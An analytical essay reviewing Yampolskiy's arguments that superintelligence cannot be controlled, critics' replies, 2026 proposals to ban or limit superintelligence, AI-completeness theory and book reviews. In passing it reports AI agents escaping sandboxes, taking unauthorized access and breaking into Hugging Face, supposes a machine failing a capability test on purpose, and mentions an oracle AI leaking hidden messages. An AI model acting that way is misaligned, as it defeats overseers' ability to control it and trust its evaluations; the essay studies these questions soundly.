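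Disaster need not be inevitable if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks add up to only 2%, so the chance of never having a disaster is about 98%, however long people wait. Nobody knows whether the real risk would fall like this. Safety methods may improve with experience, but a system that keeps getting smarter may find new ways around them. Yampolskiy is right that people could not call a system with even a small, falling risk 100% safe, but they might reasonably call it safe enough.

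His other reason is that people will eventually have to face a self-improving superintelligence as technology advances. Planning for the worst case makes sense in computer security, because an attacker will look for it. But people can decide not to build a self-improving superintelligence, and Yampolskiy recommends considering moratoriums. If those could succeed, the worst case is not inevitable.

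The paper also qualifies its strongest claims. It states that no controllable design exists, but also that people can trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. It ends by calling for more safety research, arguing that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. If that is true, people can reduce the risk, and the impossibility of perfect control doesn't determine by how much.

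### Critics and answers

One commenter on the summary by von Wendt and Ellen agreed that controlling a superintelligence would be very hard but denied that the arguments prove it impossible. The commenter complained that the arguments depend on unusual meanings of words, and that Yampolskiy discusses the two extremes, explicit and delegated control, but dismisses everything in between without showing that nothing there could work. This is a fair criticism of the argument from the four kinds of control. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, thought the summary was partly to blame because it highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold the survey of impossibility results.

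*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes the same reply to the undecidability theorem, arguing that it does not rule out practical work on the safety of future AI systems.

Yampolskiy answers several critics in the paper, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had argued that people can design a machine to be controllable, rather than having to control whatever they are handed, as if it had arrived from outer space. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but thinks it unlikely in practice. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them go to its safety workshop. Even if each of those 100 is ten times as productive as anyone else, they do only 1,000 of 10,900 units of work, or about 9%. He concludes that the first general AI has a roughly 91% chance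 of coming from people who did not design it for safety.

That estimate assumes the first general AI will come from a randomly chosen researcher. A large AI system is the work of a whole company, and the share of safety researchers at a conference is a poor guide to how a company makes decisions. Even a carelessly designed program is a particular program, which people may be able to analyze. Yampolskiy's broader concern, that developers will build a general AI before they know how to control it, is more convincing than the estimate.

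Russell also proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction. Yampolskiy replied that a machine that doesn't know how it should do its job is not under safe control. That doesn't seem to follow, since a new nurse who isn't sure of a dose and asks a doctor is safer than one who is confident and wrong.

Other critics question whether anyone could know that control is impossible. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, pointed out that such a claim covers every possible mind, including human ones, some of which are kind and want to be kinder. A single controllable or friendly design would refute it. Christiano argued that failing to solve a problem so far is not strong evidence that nobody can solve it. Yampolskiy responds that the burden of proof lies with those who say the problem is solvable, and that so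 far they have offered only opinions. This is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to build a superintelligence, and Britain regulates oil platforms the same way. But it does not show that control is impossible, because control could be possible even if nobody has proved it.

Critics can also point out that people already control things they can't fully predict or understand. Voters remove governments, and shareholders replace managers who know far more about the company than they do. Audits, elections, courts and competition make this possible. The comparison is limited because managers are human, need other people's cooperation, and usually can't act faster than a court. Yampolskiy quotes a writer who uses corporations to argue the opposite, since powerful ones often find ways to act immorally within the law.

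Yampolskiy uses babies as an analogy. Much more intelligent adults look after them, and they are far better off for it, but they are not in control. The example shows that a less capable being can be safe in the care of a more capable one, which supports his view that safety and control don't always go together. However, evolution gave parents a strong concern for their children, and nobody knows how to give an AI a comparable concern for people.

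### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent, which is the picture this debate rests on. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They intend the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how people should treat AI.

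They expect AI to change society gradually, because organizations need time to adopt new technology and adapt to it. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change its surroundings. On this view, a system doesn't take over just because it becomes more capable. People have to give it access to money, machines or networks, and they can limit that access, monitor how the system uses it and withdraw it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes the essay as arguing that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

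If they are right, Yampolskiy's worst case is a poor guide to policy, because people would meet a long series of easier cases first and could learn from each. They dispute that a self-improving superintelligence is likely to appear suddenly, or to have much power when it does, but they don't refute his claim about what would happen if one existed.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual impact does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, and rejects the idea that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish adds that the profit motive and an arms race between the United States and China could remove the obstacles that usually slow a technology's spread.

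Events in 2026 give both sides some support. AI has spread very quickly inside the companies that make it, where models already lead a substantial share of the research, so slow adoption elsewhere may not delay better AI by much. Anthropic screens its agents' actions, an ordinary precaution of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor favor, and finds this practical on a very large scale. But OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and gained access that nobody had given them. A policy of limiting an AI's power therefore has to address systems that can take more power on their own, as well as people who give it to them.

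### What different parties conclude in late 2026

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to outlaw superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". A prohibition would be justified, even without proof that control is impossible, if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence and a failure could not be undone.

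Yampolskiy's own recommendations in 2020 were milder. He wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI, and to investigate using many powerful but narrow systems instead of a single general one. Each narrow system would be easier to control, though he noted that together they might act as a general AI.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United States and Britain have begun to propose bills to ban superintelligent AI. More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

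A ban also has to define what it prohibits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the US senator's bill would ban, by its sponsors' own account. Some campaigners might welcome a ban on current AI, but a law meant only for future systems would need a test to distinguish them from current ones.

OpenAI's leaders now accept part of the uncontrollability thesis. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. This is close to Yampolskiy's claim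 about delegated control, that an AI can serve people's interests without being under their control. But Altman and Brockman conclude that companies should proceed in steps, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

Such limits require an agreed way to measure capability. A single test score would be a poor guide, because two models with the same score can differ greatly in what they can do, depending on their training and tools.

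The proposal also relies on companies to respect the limits. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds. The report came a week after OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that people can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The arguments in *On Controllability of AI* are unlikely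 to change that belief, because they are strongest against perfect safety, and Amodei claims only that people can make the risk very small.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. He also proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the development of the most advanced models (listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

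The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this does not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but disagrees seriously with parts of it. The group believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States is not that far ahead of China, the group wants companies to pause as soon as possible and governments to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks fail because China is determined to race, the group wants American companies to resume development as slowly as they can without falling behind.

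## AI-completeness: which problems need human-level intelligence

Bans on superintelligence, limits on capability and stronger containers for stronger systems all require a way to tell how capable a machine is. One approach is to look for tasks that only a machine with human-level intelligence could do, which researchers call AI-complete. If a task is truly AI-complete, a machine that can do it can also do everything else that people can.

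### The analogy with NP-completeness

The term "AI-complete" comes from NP-completeness, an idea in the theory of how long computers take to solve problems. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n². It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose a salesman wants to know whether any route through 50 cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometers. Anyone can check a given route by adding up the distances, but no known algorithm finds such a route in polynomial time. For n = 50, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 2,500, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁵.

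An NP-complete problem is in NP, and every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. The traveling salesman problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. Once one problem is known to be NP-complete, a researcher can prove that another problem in NP is too by reducing the first to the second.

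Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, had an entry for it by 1991, which Yampolskiy quotes in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012). The entry's examples were seeing and understanding language as well as a person does. Attempts to build either as a separate skill had failed because both seemed to need so much background knowledge. A translator who puts "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too narrow" into French, for example, has to choose a gender for "it". To choose correctly, the translator must know that "it" is the door, since a narrow piano would fit through more easily.

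A 1992 encyclopedia of AI added problem solving and reasoning to the list of proposed AI-complete problems, but its arguments were loose. It said that interpreting images needs general intelligence if "interpreting" is defined broadly enough, but nearly any task would qualify if defined that broadly. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the notion worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete" in *AI-completeness* (2007), part of a mailing-list discussion among logicians.

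### Hardness by agreement

An early attempt at a precise definition came from computer security. To keep out automated programs, websites needed problems that are easy for people and hard for computers. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) studied tests of this kind, such as reading a distorted word.

In one definition, an AI problem consists of a set of questions, a probability distribution over those questions, and a function that gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of people must be able to answer the questions with more than a chosen accuracy. A program solves the problem if it reaches that accuracy within a chosen time. The problem is hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find.

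Von Ahn and colleagues based their mathematical definition on agreement because proof may be impossible. If the brain works mechanically, it is in effect a program that passes the test, so nobody can prove that no program could. Cryptographers also rely on agreement when they assume that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers.

The paper's proofs are reductions. A program that defeats a given CAPTCHA can be used to solve the image-recognition problem behind it, so either the CAPTCHA works or somebody has made progress in AI. Websites can widen a small gap between people and programs by repeating the test. If people read 90% of the words and the best program reads 10%, a site that shows three words and requires at least two correct answers admits 97.2% of people and 2.8% of programs.

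Programs eventually learned to read the distorted words in CAPTCHAs. *AI-Completeness* (Šekrst, 2020) describes a neural network that solved the CAPTCHAs of several sites with 100% accuracy, taking about a twentieth of a second for each on an ordinary computer. Experts had once agreed that this problem was hard, but the network could do nothing else. Von Ahn and colleagues had not claimed that solving it would require broader abilities, since a problem can be hard by their definition without being AI-complete.

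### Measuring human and machine effort

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposes a model of computation in which a computer can ask a person questions. The effort a task requires has two parts, the person's and the machine's. According to a University of Illinois project description, the motivation was Eyal Amir's view that AI researchers had been solving pieces of their problems in isolation and missing what the problems have in common.

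In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. Suppose a program passes by forwarding every message to a person. The table shows how the effort grows with the number of sentences, n, according to Šekrst.

| Arrangement | Person's effort | Machine's effort |
|---|---|---|
| The person remembers the conversation | n | n |
| The machine resends the whole conversation each time, and reading takes no effort | n | n² |
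| The machine resends it, and reading takes time | n² | n² |

With resending, a conversation of 100 sentences requires the machine to send 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 sentences. Doubling the conversation to 200 sentences raises the total to 20,100, about four times as many.

Shahaf and Amir's model also allows for people who are slow, who are right only some of the time, or who work better for pay, which makes it useful for services that already combine people and software. Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014), in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, used a similar model to compare several such systems. Progress in AI would show up as a falling human share of the work, though even a small share may still be difficult. If a program drafts a contract and a lawyer spends a minute on the one clause that matters, the lawyer's work may be the part that needs human-level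 intelligence.

### The human oracle

Yampolskiy wanted a full theory on the model of NP-completeness. In his 2012 paper he imagined a function, the human oracle, that takes a piece of text and returns another. It has nothing to do with oracle AI. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers. He described two versions. HumanBest can do whatever any human mind can do, and HumanAverage gives the average decision of all human minds. He then defined four terms:

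- An AI problem is one that the human oracle can solve.
- An AI-complete problem is an AI problem to which every other AI problem reduces in polynomial time.
- An AI-hard problem is one to which some AI-complete problem reduces. People may or may not be able to solve it.
- An AI-easy problem is one that an ordinary computer could solve in polynomial time if it could consult an oracle for some AI problem.

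McCarthy's candidate illustrates the difference between AI-complete and AI-hard problems. It was to decide whether a sentence of first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical proof, is true under every interpretation. No algorithm can do this for every sentence. Joe Shipman (2007) replied in the same discussion that the problem looks AI-hard, but would be AI-complete only if people could compute things that no computer can.

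For his first AI-complete problem Yampolskiy chose the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The proof goes as follows:

1. The human oracle gives human answers, so it can pass the test. The Turing test is therefore an AI problem.
2. Take any other AI problem. Each instance is a text that the oracle turns into an answer.
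3. Use the text as a question from the judge, and the oracle's answer as the reply the judge expects.
4. Copying a text into a conversation takes very little time, so this is a polynomial-time reduction.
5. Every AI problem therefore reduces to the Turing test, which makes the test AI-complete.

To get a diagnosis for a rash, for example, the judge would describe the rash and ask what it is.

### From the Turing test to other problems

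Yampolskiy then used reductions, as Karp had, to classify other problems as AI-complete. A machine that could answer any question as well as people do could also pass the Turing test, by treating each remark from the judge as a question. The questions must be able to refer to earlier ones. Without that condition, Yampolskiy thought, IBM's Watson, which had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could already handle the task. He made a similar argument for speech understanding. Ordinary text-to-speech software can turn a written question into a spoken one, so a machine that understood speech as people do could also answer written questions.

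Chess does not qualify as AI-complete because a starting position holds too little information to encode most of a Turing test judge's questions. There are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so one position can carry about 148 bits, or 18 characters of text. A chess move would also be a poor way to answer the questions.

Programming, in Yampolskiy's sense, means turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets every stated and unstated requirement. For example, a student asked for a tic-tac-toe program knows without being told that it should not take an hour over each move. The Turing test can be reduced to programming by requesting, for each of the judge's remarks, a program that replies as an average person would. Running these programs in turn passes the test, so programming is at least as hard as the Turing test.

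Yampolskiy classified programming as AI-hard rather than AI-complete because some assignments, such as "Write a program to pass Turing Test", were not known to be within human ability. People have since written such programs, which shows that the set of AI problems changes as people learn to do more. His classification still holds because nobody can write a program that plays perfect chess.

### Faults in the proof

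The proof depends on an oracle that combines the best of all minds, but a machine passes the Turing test by resembling one ordinary person. Most people given a description of a rash would say they don't know what it is, so a machine can give the same reply and be convincing without diagnosing anything. In Turing's sample conversation, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets a total that is 100 too low.

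HumanBest would also have trouble passing. A partner who could diagnose a rash, translate a Finnish contract and prove a new theorem in one conversation would obviously not be an ordinary person. Yampolskiy himself made a related point in a later paper, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). He imagines a company whose "human-level" AI can't multiply 317 by 913 because most people can't either, and observes that no individual has the combined abilities of all people. HumanAverage would pass easily, but the test would then be at most as hard as the problems average people can solve, which excludes most of medicine and mathematics.

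This fault could be repaired by having the judge compare the machine with a panel of the best experts in every field and pass it only if its answers are as good as theirs. The reduction then works, but it establishes very little, because a test in which the judge may set any task people can do is obviously as hard as any of those tasks. Shipman described Turing's game as "practically the definition of AI-complete". NP-completeness is more interesting because it is not obvious that every other problem in NP can be reduced to a narrow question about a salesman's route.

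The oracle is also not a well-defined function. A function gives one output for each input, but a poem has many good translations, and experts disagree about how to treat a patient. Yampolskiy recognized the ambiguity and suggested combining many people's answers. Averaging works for guesses of an ox's weight, but not for translations. A better definition would allow a set of acceptable answers and state who decides which answers qualify. For example, a translation might count if most of 100 qualified translators accept it.

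Even so, the acceptable answers would depend on human behavior, which nobody has described mathematically. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises this objection to a different argument, that no machine could feasibly learn to behave as people do. Nobody can prove a reduction to a problem about human behavior without exactly defining the distribution of that behavior, though someone might test the reduction by experiment. The same applies to the human oracle, so a repaired version could support experiments but not theorems.

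The most technical fault is that polynomial time describes how running time grows as inputs grow without limit, while human abilities are bounded. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 8.4 billion words in 80 years, so no person could answer a question longer than that. Pooling everyone's reading would raise the limit but not remove it. Below any fixed limit there are only finitely many questions, so a program could in principle look up each answer in a table. The table would be larger than the universe, but its size would be fixed, so the lookup would still count as polynomial time.

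Taken literally, then, the definition makes every AI problem solvable in polynomial time. It also makes every AI problem reducible to every other, because the reduction can use the table instead of a solution to the other problem. Chess is then AI-complete, as is the Turing test, and the theory can no longer distinguish AI problems by difficulty.

Von Ahn and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the accuracy and running time in advance, noting that their AI problems "do not deal with asymptotics". One could restrict reductions in a similar way by requiring the conversion program to be short, to run within a second and to contain no stored answers. These requirements would allow text-to-speech software but exclude the giant table. Claims of completeness would then be engineering claims that people can test, and they might change as tools improve.

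### Completeness of methods

Timothy Chow (2007), the mathematician who started the mailing-list discussion, defined "AI-complete" without using reductions. He called a problem AI-complete if the methods used to build a machine that solves it would also work for building machines to solve any other problem that requires intelligence, even if the original machine could not solve those problems itself. Tic-tac-toe is not AI-complete, because writing a program to play it doesn't show how to build a machine mathematician. Chow suggested that writing great novels and, more controversially, producing first-rate original mathematics might be AI-complete.

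He guessed that no two-player strategy game people can comfortably play is AI-complete, including Go, at which computers were then "hopelessly bad". He argued that chess would turn out like Othello, where programs needed only a few ideas and a lot of computing power to surpass people. Chow later added that the time allowed might matter, since a game of Go takes hours, while novels and mathematics take years and often a whole community.

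In 2016 a deep neural network beat a world champion at Go. Whether this refutes Chow's guess depends on what counts as a method. Deep neural networks as a general method have carried over to language, images and code, but the particular way of training one to play Go has carried over much less. Another participant, Mitch Harris (2007), thought that using a very large neural network on an AI-complete problem would be like cheating, but AI has since made most of its progress on the problems in that discussion by using such networks.

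### Turing tests since 2025

Claims that a machine had passed the Turing test used to be easy to dismiss. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of its judges, partly by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”* that Turing had predicted machines would fool people 30% of the time by 2000 but had never made that figure the pass mark.

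Results since 2025 are much stronger. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then choose the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a certain kind of person, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, also without those instructions, 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. GPT-4o knew vastly more than ELIZA, so the judges were clearly not measuring knowledge.

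*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that earlier models passed the test in English, with participants in the United States and elaborate prompts, and that other versions of the test gave different results. It reports that a model has now also passed in Finland, in Finnish, which has much less text to learn from. It also describes a test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about physical experience.

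The difficulty of the Turing test depends on the judges, the time they have, the language used and the person the machine competes against. A five-minute chat between strangers tests few of the problems that people can solve, so passing it is weak evidence that a machine can solve the rest. Yampolskiy's reduction requires a judge who can ask any question and recognize a good answer.

### Whether the rest followed

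The Turing test in its usual short form does not appear to be AI-complete. If it were, models released after GPT-4.5 should be able to do any intellectual job a person can. But Anthropic estimated that Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

Most people couldn't do that work either, but some can, which makes it an AI problem in Yampolskiy's sense. Being able to pass for human in conversation did not make AI systems able to do it unaided.

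Whether programming is AI-hard is harder to judge. If it is, a machine that had truly solved it could do everything people can. Claude wrote its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem largely on its own, and writing such a proof is much like writing a program. But the proof succeeds if a proof checker accepts it, whereas programming in Yampolskiy's sense includes requirements nobody has stated.

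Completeness concerns every instance of a problem, while users mostly care about typical ones. The traveling salesman problem is NP-complete, for example, but Šekrst notes that people find nearly optimal routes without having a fast method for every map. Yampolskiy's reduction of the Turing test to programming calls for programs that each answer a single remark as an average person would, and these are very different from the programs that software companies normally write. A model can therefore be excellent at ordinary programming without gaining any of the abilities that the reduction implies.

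There is also some evidence that AI systems gain abilities separately. The network that read CAPTCHAs could not hold a conversation, and it came years before GPT-4.5 passed for human in one. But reading distorted words is only a small part of human vision, so this is weak evidence about vision as a whole.

Language and vision were both on the 1992 list. If each could easily be reduced to the other, a model good at one would be about equally good at the other. Converting written language to speech is easy because text-to-speech software already exists. There is no comparably easy way to turn a picture into words, because describing a picture accurately already requires vision.

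Chow's definition holds up better, since similar methods produced models that can hold conversations, persuade people to choose wrong quiz answers and write computer-checked proofs. But these abilities emerged at different times and remain uneven, so even a strong result on one problem is a poor basis for predicting when the next will be solved.

A defender of the theory can answer that nobody has yet fully solved an AI-complete problem, and that a machine able to satisfy expert judges on any subject could also do a researcher's job unaided. That is probably true, but it means developers could confirm that the machine had solved the AI-complete problem only by checking that it could do everything else.

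### A warning sign for human-level AI

Yampolskiy proposed that any AI-complete problem could serve as a test of whether a machine had reached human-level intelligence. Such a test would be useful for control, since Babcock and colleagues' light containment only has to last until developers notice a breakthrough. The test measures performance, so it avoids the problem that recognizing intelligence from a program's code is undecidable.

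If developers had used the short Turing test as an alarm for human-level AI, it would have gone off in 2025, when the models that passed it were far from able to replace skilled staff. A late alarm is more dangerous than an early one. Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that an AI can be dangerous without being general, and that superiority in "a few strategic domains" is enough. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI models were still well short of doing everything that people can. Developers who had waited for a general test of human-level ability would have prepared too late, and a direct test of hacking skill would have served them better.

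A machine that was hiding its abilities could also fail the test on purpose.

Yampolskiy's 2021 paper gives another reason to doubt the alarm. He defines a general AI as one that can learn anything any agent can learn, including things no person could, such as predicting whether someone smokes from a photograph of their retina. By that definition, a general AI is superintelligent from the start, so it has no period at human level during which people could sound a warning. But this conclusion follows from the definition and does not apply to a machine that only matches people at what people do. Such a machine could exist for some time before anyone built a more capable one.

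### Safety tasks as AI-complete problems

Some writers have suggested that getting a machine to understand what people want, a central safety task, requires general intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* recalls an old computer whose DWIM ("Do What I Mean") command tried to work out what the user had intended after a mistake, and calls grasping the intent behind instructions a problem "that requires understanding intelligence itself". Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, argues that concepts in general are complicated and depend on context, so getting an AI to understand human values is a special case of getting AI right.

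Neither is a proof of completeness. To prove that understanding values is AI-complete, somebody would have to reduce every other AI problem to it. Sotala's point concerns the opposite reduction, which treats understanding values as a special case of a more general problem. A special case can be much easier than the general problem, as tic-tac-toe is easier than games in general.

Such a reduction is possible if "understanding values" is defined broadly enough. For example, the question of whether a proof is valid can be rephrased as whether a person who wanted a valid proof would be satisfied with this one on full reflection. Any question about the quality of an answer can be rephrased this way, so a machine that could always predict informed satisfaction would have to know everything people know. But a machine needs much less knowledge to recognize that people object to being poisoned. Like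 the encyclopedia's argument about vision, this one works only if the task is defined very broadly.

If the broad version is AI-complete, nobody can finish a module that fully understands human values and then build a human-level AI around it, because the module would already be a human-level AI. A weaker AI also could not fully judge a stronger one's plans, which would limit schemes such as Armstrong's chain of supervisors. A more hopeful consequence is that every human-level AI would be able to understand what people want. The remaining difficulty would be to make it care, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it.

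Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, came closest to a formal claim. They proposed that the problem of making a general AI safe reduces to the "Safe Human Problem", which is making sure a particular person is safe. A restricted Turing test about safety would supply the formal reduction, in the style of the AI-completeness proofs, but they left out the details. They also observed that culture, law, religion, punishment and reward have failed for millennia to produce reliably safe people, and that powerful dictators tend to break every rule.

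The pessimism does not follow from the reduction. If AI safety reduces to human safety, a solution for people would also give a solution for AI, but the failure to find one for people rules out only this approach to AI safety. To show that AI safety is at least as hard as human safety, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker would need the reverse reduction, from human safety to AI safety. That reduction looks doubtful, because engineers can copy a program, reset it, rerun it on the same input and change its code, and they can do none of this to a person.

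## How this work is judged as scholarship

Readers can judge this work as they would other scholarship, by asking whether its ideas are new, its formal claims are correct, its evidence supports its conclusions, its sources are reliable and fairly used, and later researchers have built on its results. A work can meet some of these standards and not others. For example, Yampolskiy took his rules of confinement from Lampson, but the safe-question protocol is his own, and a reader can find it useful while rejecting his proof about AI-completeness.

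*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research needs stricter evidence than most AI research because it tries to show that something will not happen. Good translations are enough to show that a program can translate French, but someone who claims that a program will never do serious harm has to account for the cases nobody tested. That burden falls on people who call a system safe, but anyone who claims to have proved that control is impossible still has to meet the usual standard for proofs.

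### Reviews of *Artificial Superintelligence*

Two reviewers of Yampolskiy's 2015 book *Artificial Superintelligence* (copyright 2016) reached nearly opposite verdicts. J. Beidler of the University of Scranton rated it "Highly recommended" in the March 2016 issue of CHOICE, a magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy. Beidler praised the references and thought the ninth chapter unified the book well. In the part of the review reprinted on the publisher's page for the book, Beidler explains that "AI-complete" and "AI-hard" are analogies to "NP-complete" and "NP-hard" but does not examine whether the analogy works. The review is good evidence that a professor thought students should have access to the book, but it does little to show that the proofs are correct.

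The other reviewer was Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviews books on his blog. In *Artificial Superintelligence*, McCluskey (2015) called the book "strange", said it had some entertainment value, and advised people to read other authors on the subject first. He is not an academic specialist either, but he gave examples that readers can check.

He complained that Yampolskiy had reprinted papers as chapters without fitting them together, and that some sentences seemed identical to ones in earlier chapters. The table of contents supports him. The chapter on the "Singularity Paradox" sorts proposals into the same five groups, in the same order, as Yampolskiy's 2012 survey. The first chapter is about AI-completeness, and the third also has a section on it. This is a fault of presentation and doesn't weaken the arguments, but readers can mistake the repetition for independent support.

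McCluskey also doubted Yampolskiy's grasp of practical software. He quoted a claim that AIs will try to minimize the size of their source code "to increase their speed", which he thought no experienced programmer would make. McCluskey was right to object, because short programs can be very slow. For example, the obvious short program for finding the fortieth number in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it, calls itself more than 330 million times. A slightly longer program that stores its earlier results needs about 40 additions. The mistake undermines any prediction that depends on AIs shrinking their own code, but not the argument that a confined machine could leak information or persuade its guards.

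One critic called the chapter "How to Prove You Invented Superintelligence So No One Else Can Steal It" a "cute game" for someone more interested in theory than in preventing a catastrophe. His criticism is about the chapter's relevance to safety. Proving who built a superintelligence does not make it safe, and a developer trying to reassure a regulator would more often need to prove that a system lacks some ability.

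He was puzzled by the suggestion that robots be convinced to worship humans as gods. He asked how this differed from building a friendly AI, and whether the robots might notice contradictions in their picture of human nature. The 2012 survey contains a milder version, that religious values might keep a superintelligence's behavior within socially acceptable limits. Yampolskiy then doubted all the proposals there for fitting machines into human society, because minds very different from ours might have no interest in our laws, money or religions. In the survey, at least, he was reporting the idea more than recommending it.

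Other praise for the book is less informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Superintelligence*, a short unsigned notice from a group that campaigns on AI risk, calls it an "excellent resource". The publisher's page also quotes a podcast host who compares Yampolskiy to John Connor, the hero of the *Terminator* films. Publishers choose which comments to print, so these quotes are weak evidence of what most readers thought.

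### The anthology and the 2024 book

In 2018 Yampolskiy edited an anthology of 11 influential older articles and 17 new chapters. McCluskey reviewed it that December under the book's own title, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), and found the quality highly uneven. The book presents its second half as the "Responses of Scholars" to the first, but he saw few signs that many of the authors knew what the others had written.

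Michaël Trazzi liked the book more. In *Book review AI safety and security*, he wrote that the older articles cited one another and helped him see how the ideas had developed. But he thought several of the new chapters did not really address AI safety, and that one on international relations could apply to any highly destructive weapon. Both reviewers questioned whether a chapter on voting theory belonged in the book. They disagreed about a chapter on robot software security. McCluskey thought it was out of place, while Trazzi found it eye-opening.

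Most of these complaints are about the editor's choices rather than the individual chapters. But McCluskey also objected to the substance of a chapter by the mathematician Olle Häggström, who analyzed whether a malicious oracle AI could convey a dangerous message even if it could answer only yes or no and its owners reset it after every question. McCluskey thought Häggström had concentrated too much on hidden messages and shown little interest in the many ways of keeping people from being persuaded by them.

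Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) has attracted a good deal of promotion. The publisher's page describes him as one of the founders of AI safety, and Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Controlled?* reported that his review of the literature "reveals a lack of evidence proving AI can be safely controlled". Readers could easily mistake this lack of evidence for proof that people can't control AI.

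The book's title encourages readers to confuse imperfect control with no control. In the abstract of his 2022 journal article on the same subject, Yampolskiy concludes that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". The title omits "fully", although his proofs are strongest against perfect control.

### Use of sources

The strangest example in McCluskey's review is the hope that AIs will need people's psychokinetic abilities, meaning the power to move or change things by thought. The suggestion also appears in the 2012 survey, where Yampolskiy mentions "peer-reviewed experiments showing that human consciousness can affect Random Number Generators" and adds that superintelligent machines might want that kind of control. He cites a 2008 article by Peter Bancel and Roger Nelson in the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, which specializes in subjects outside mainstream science. Most scientists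 do not accept that minds can affect such devices.

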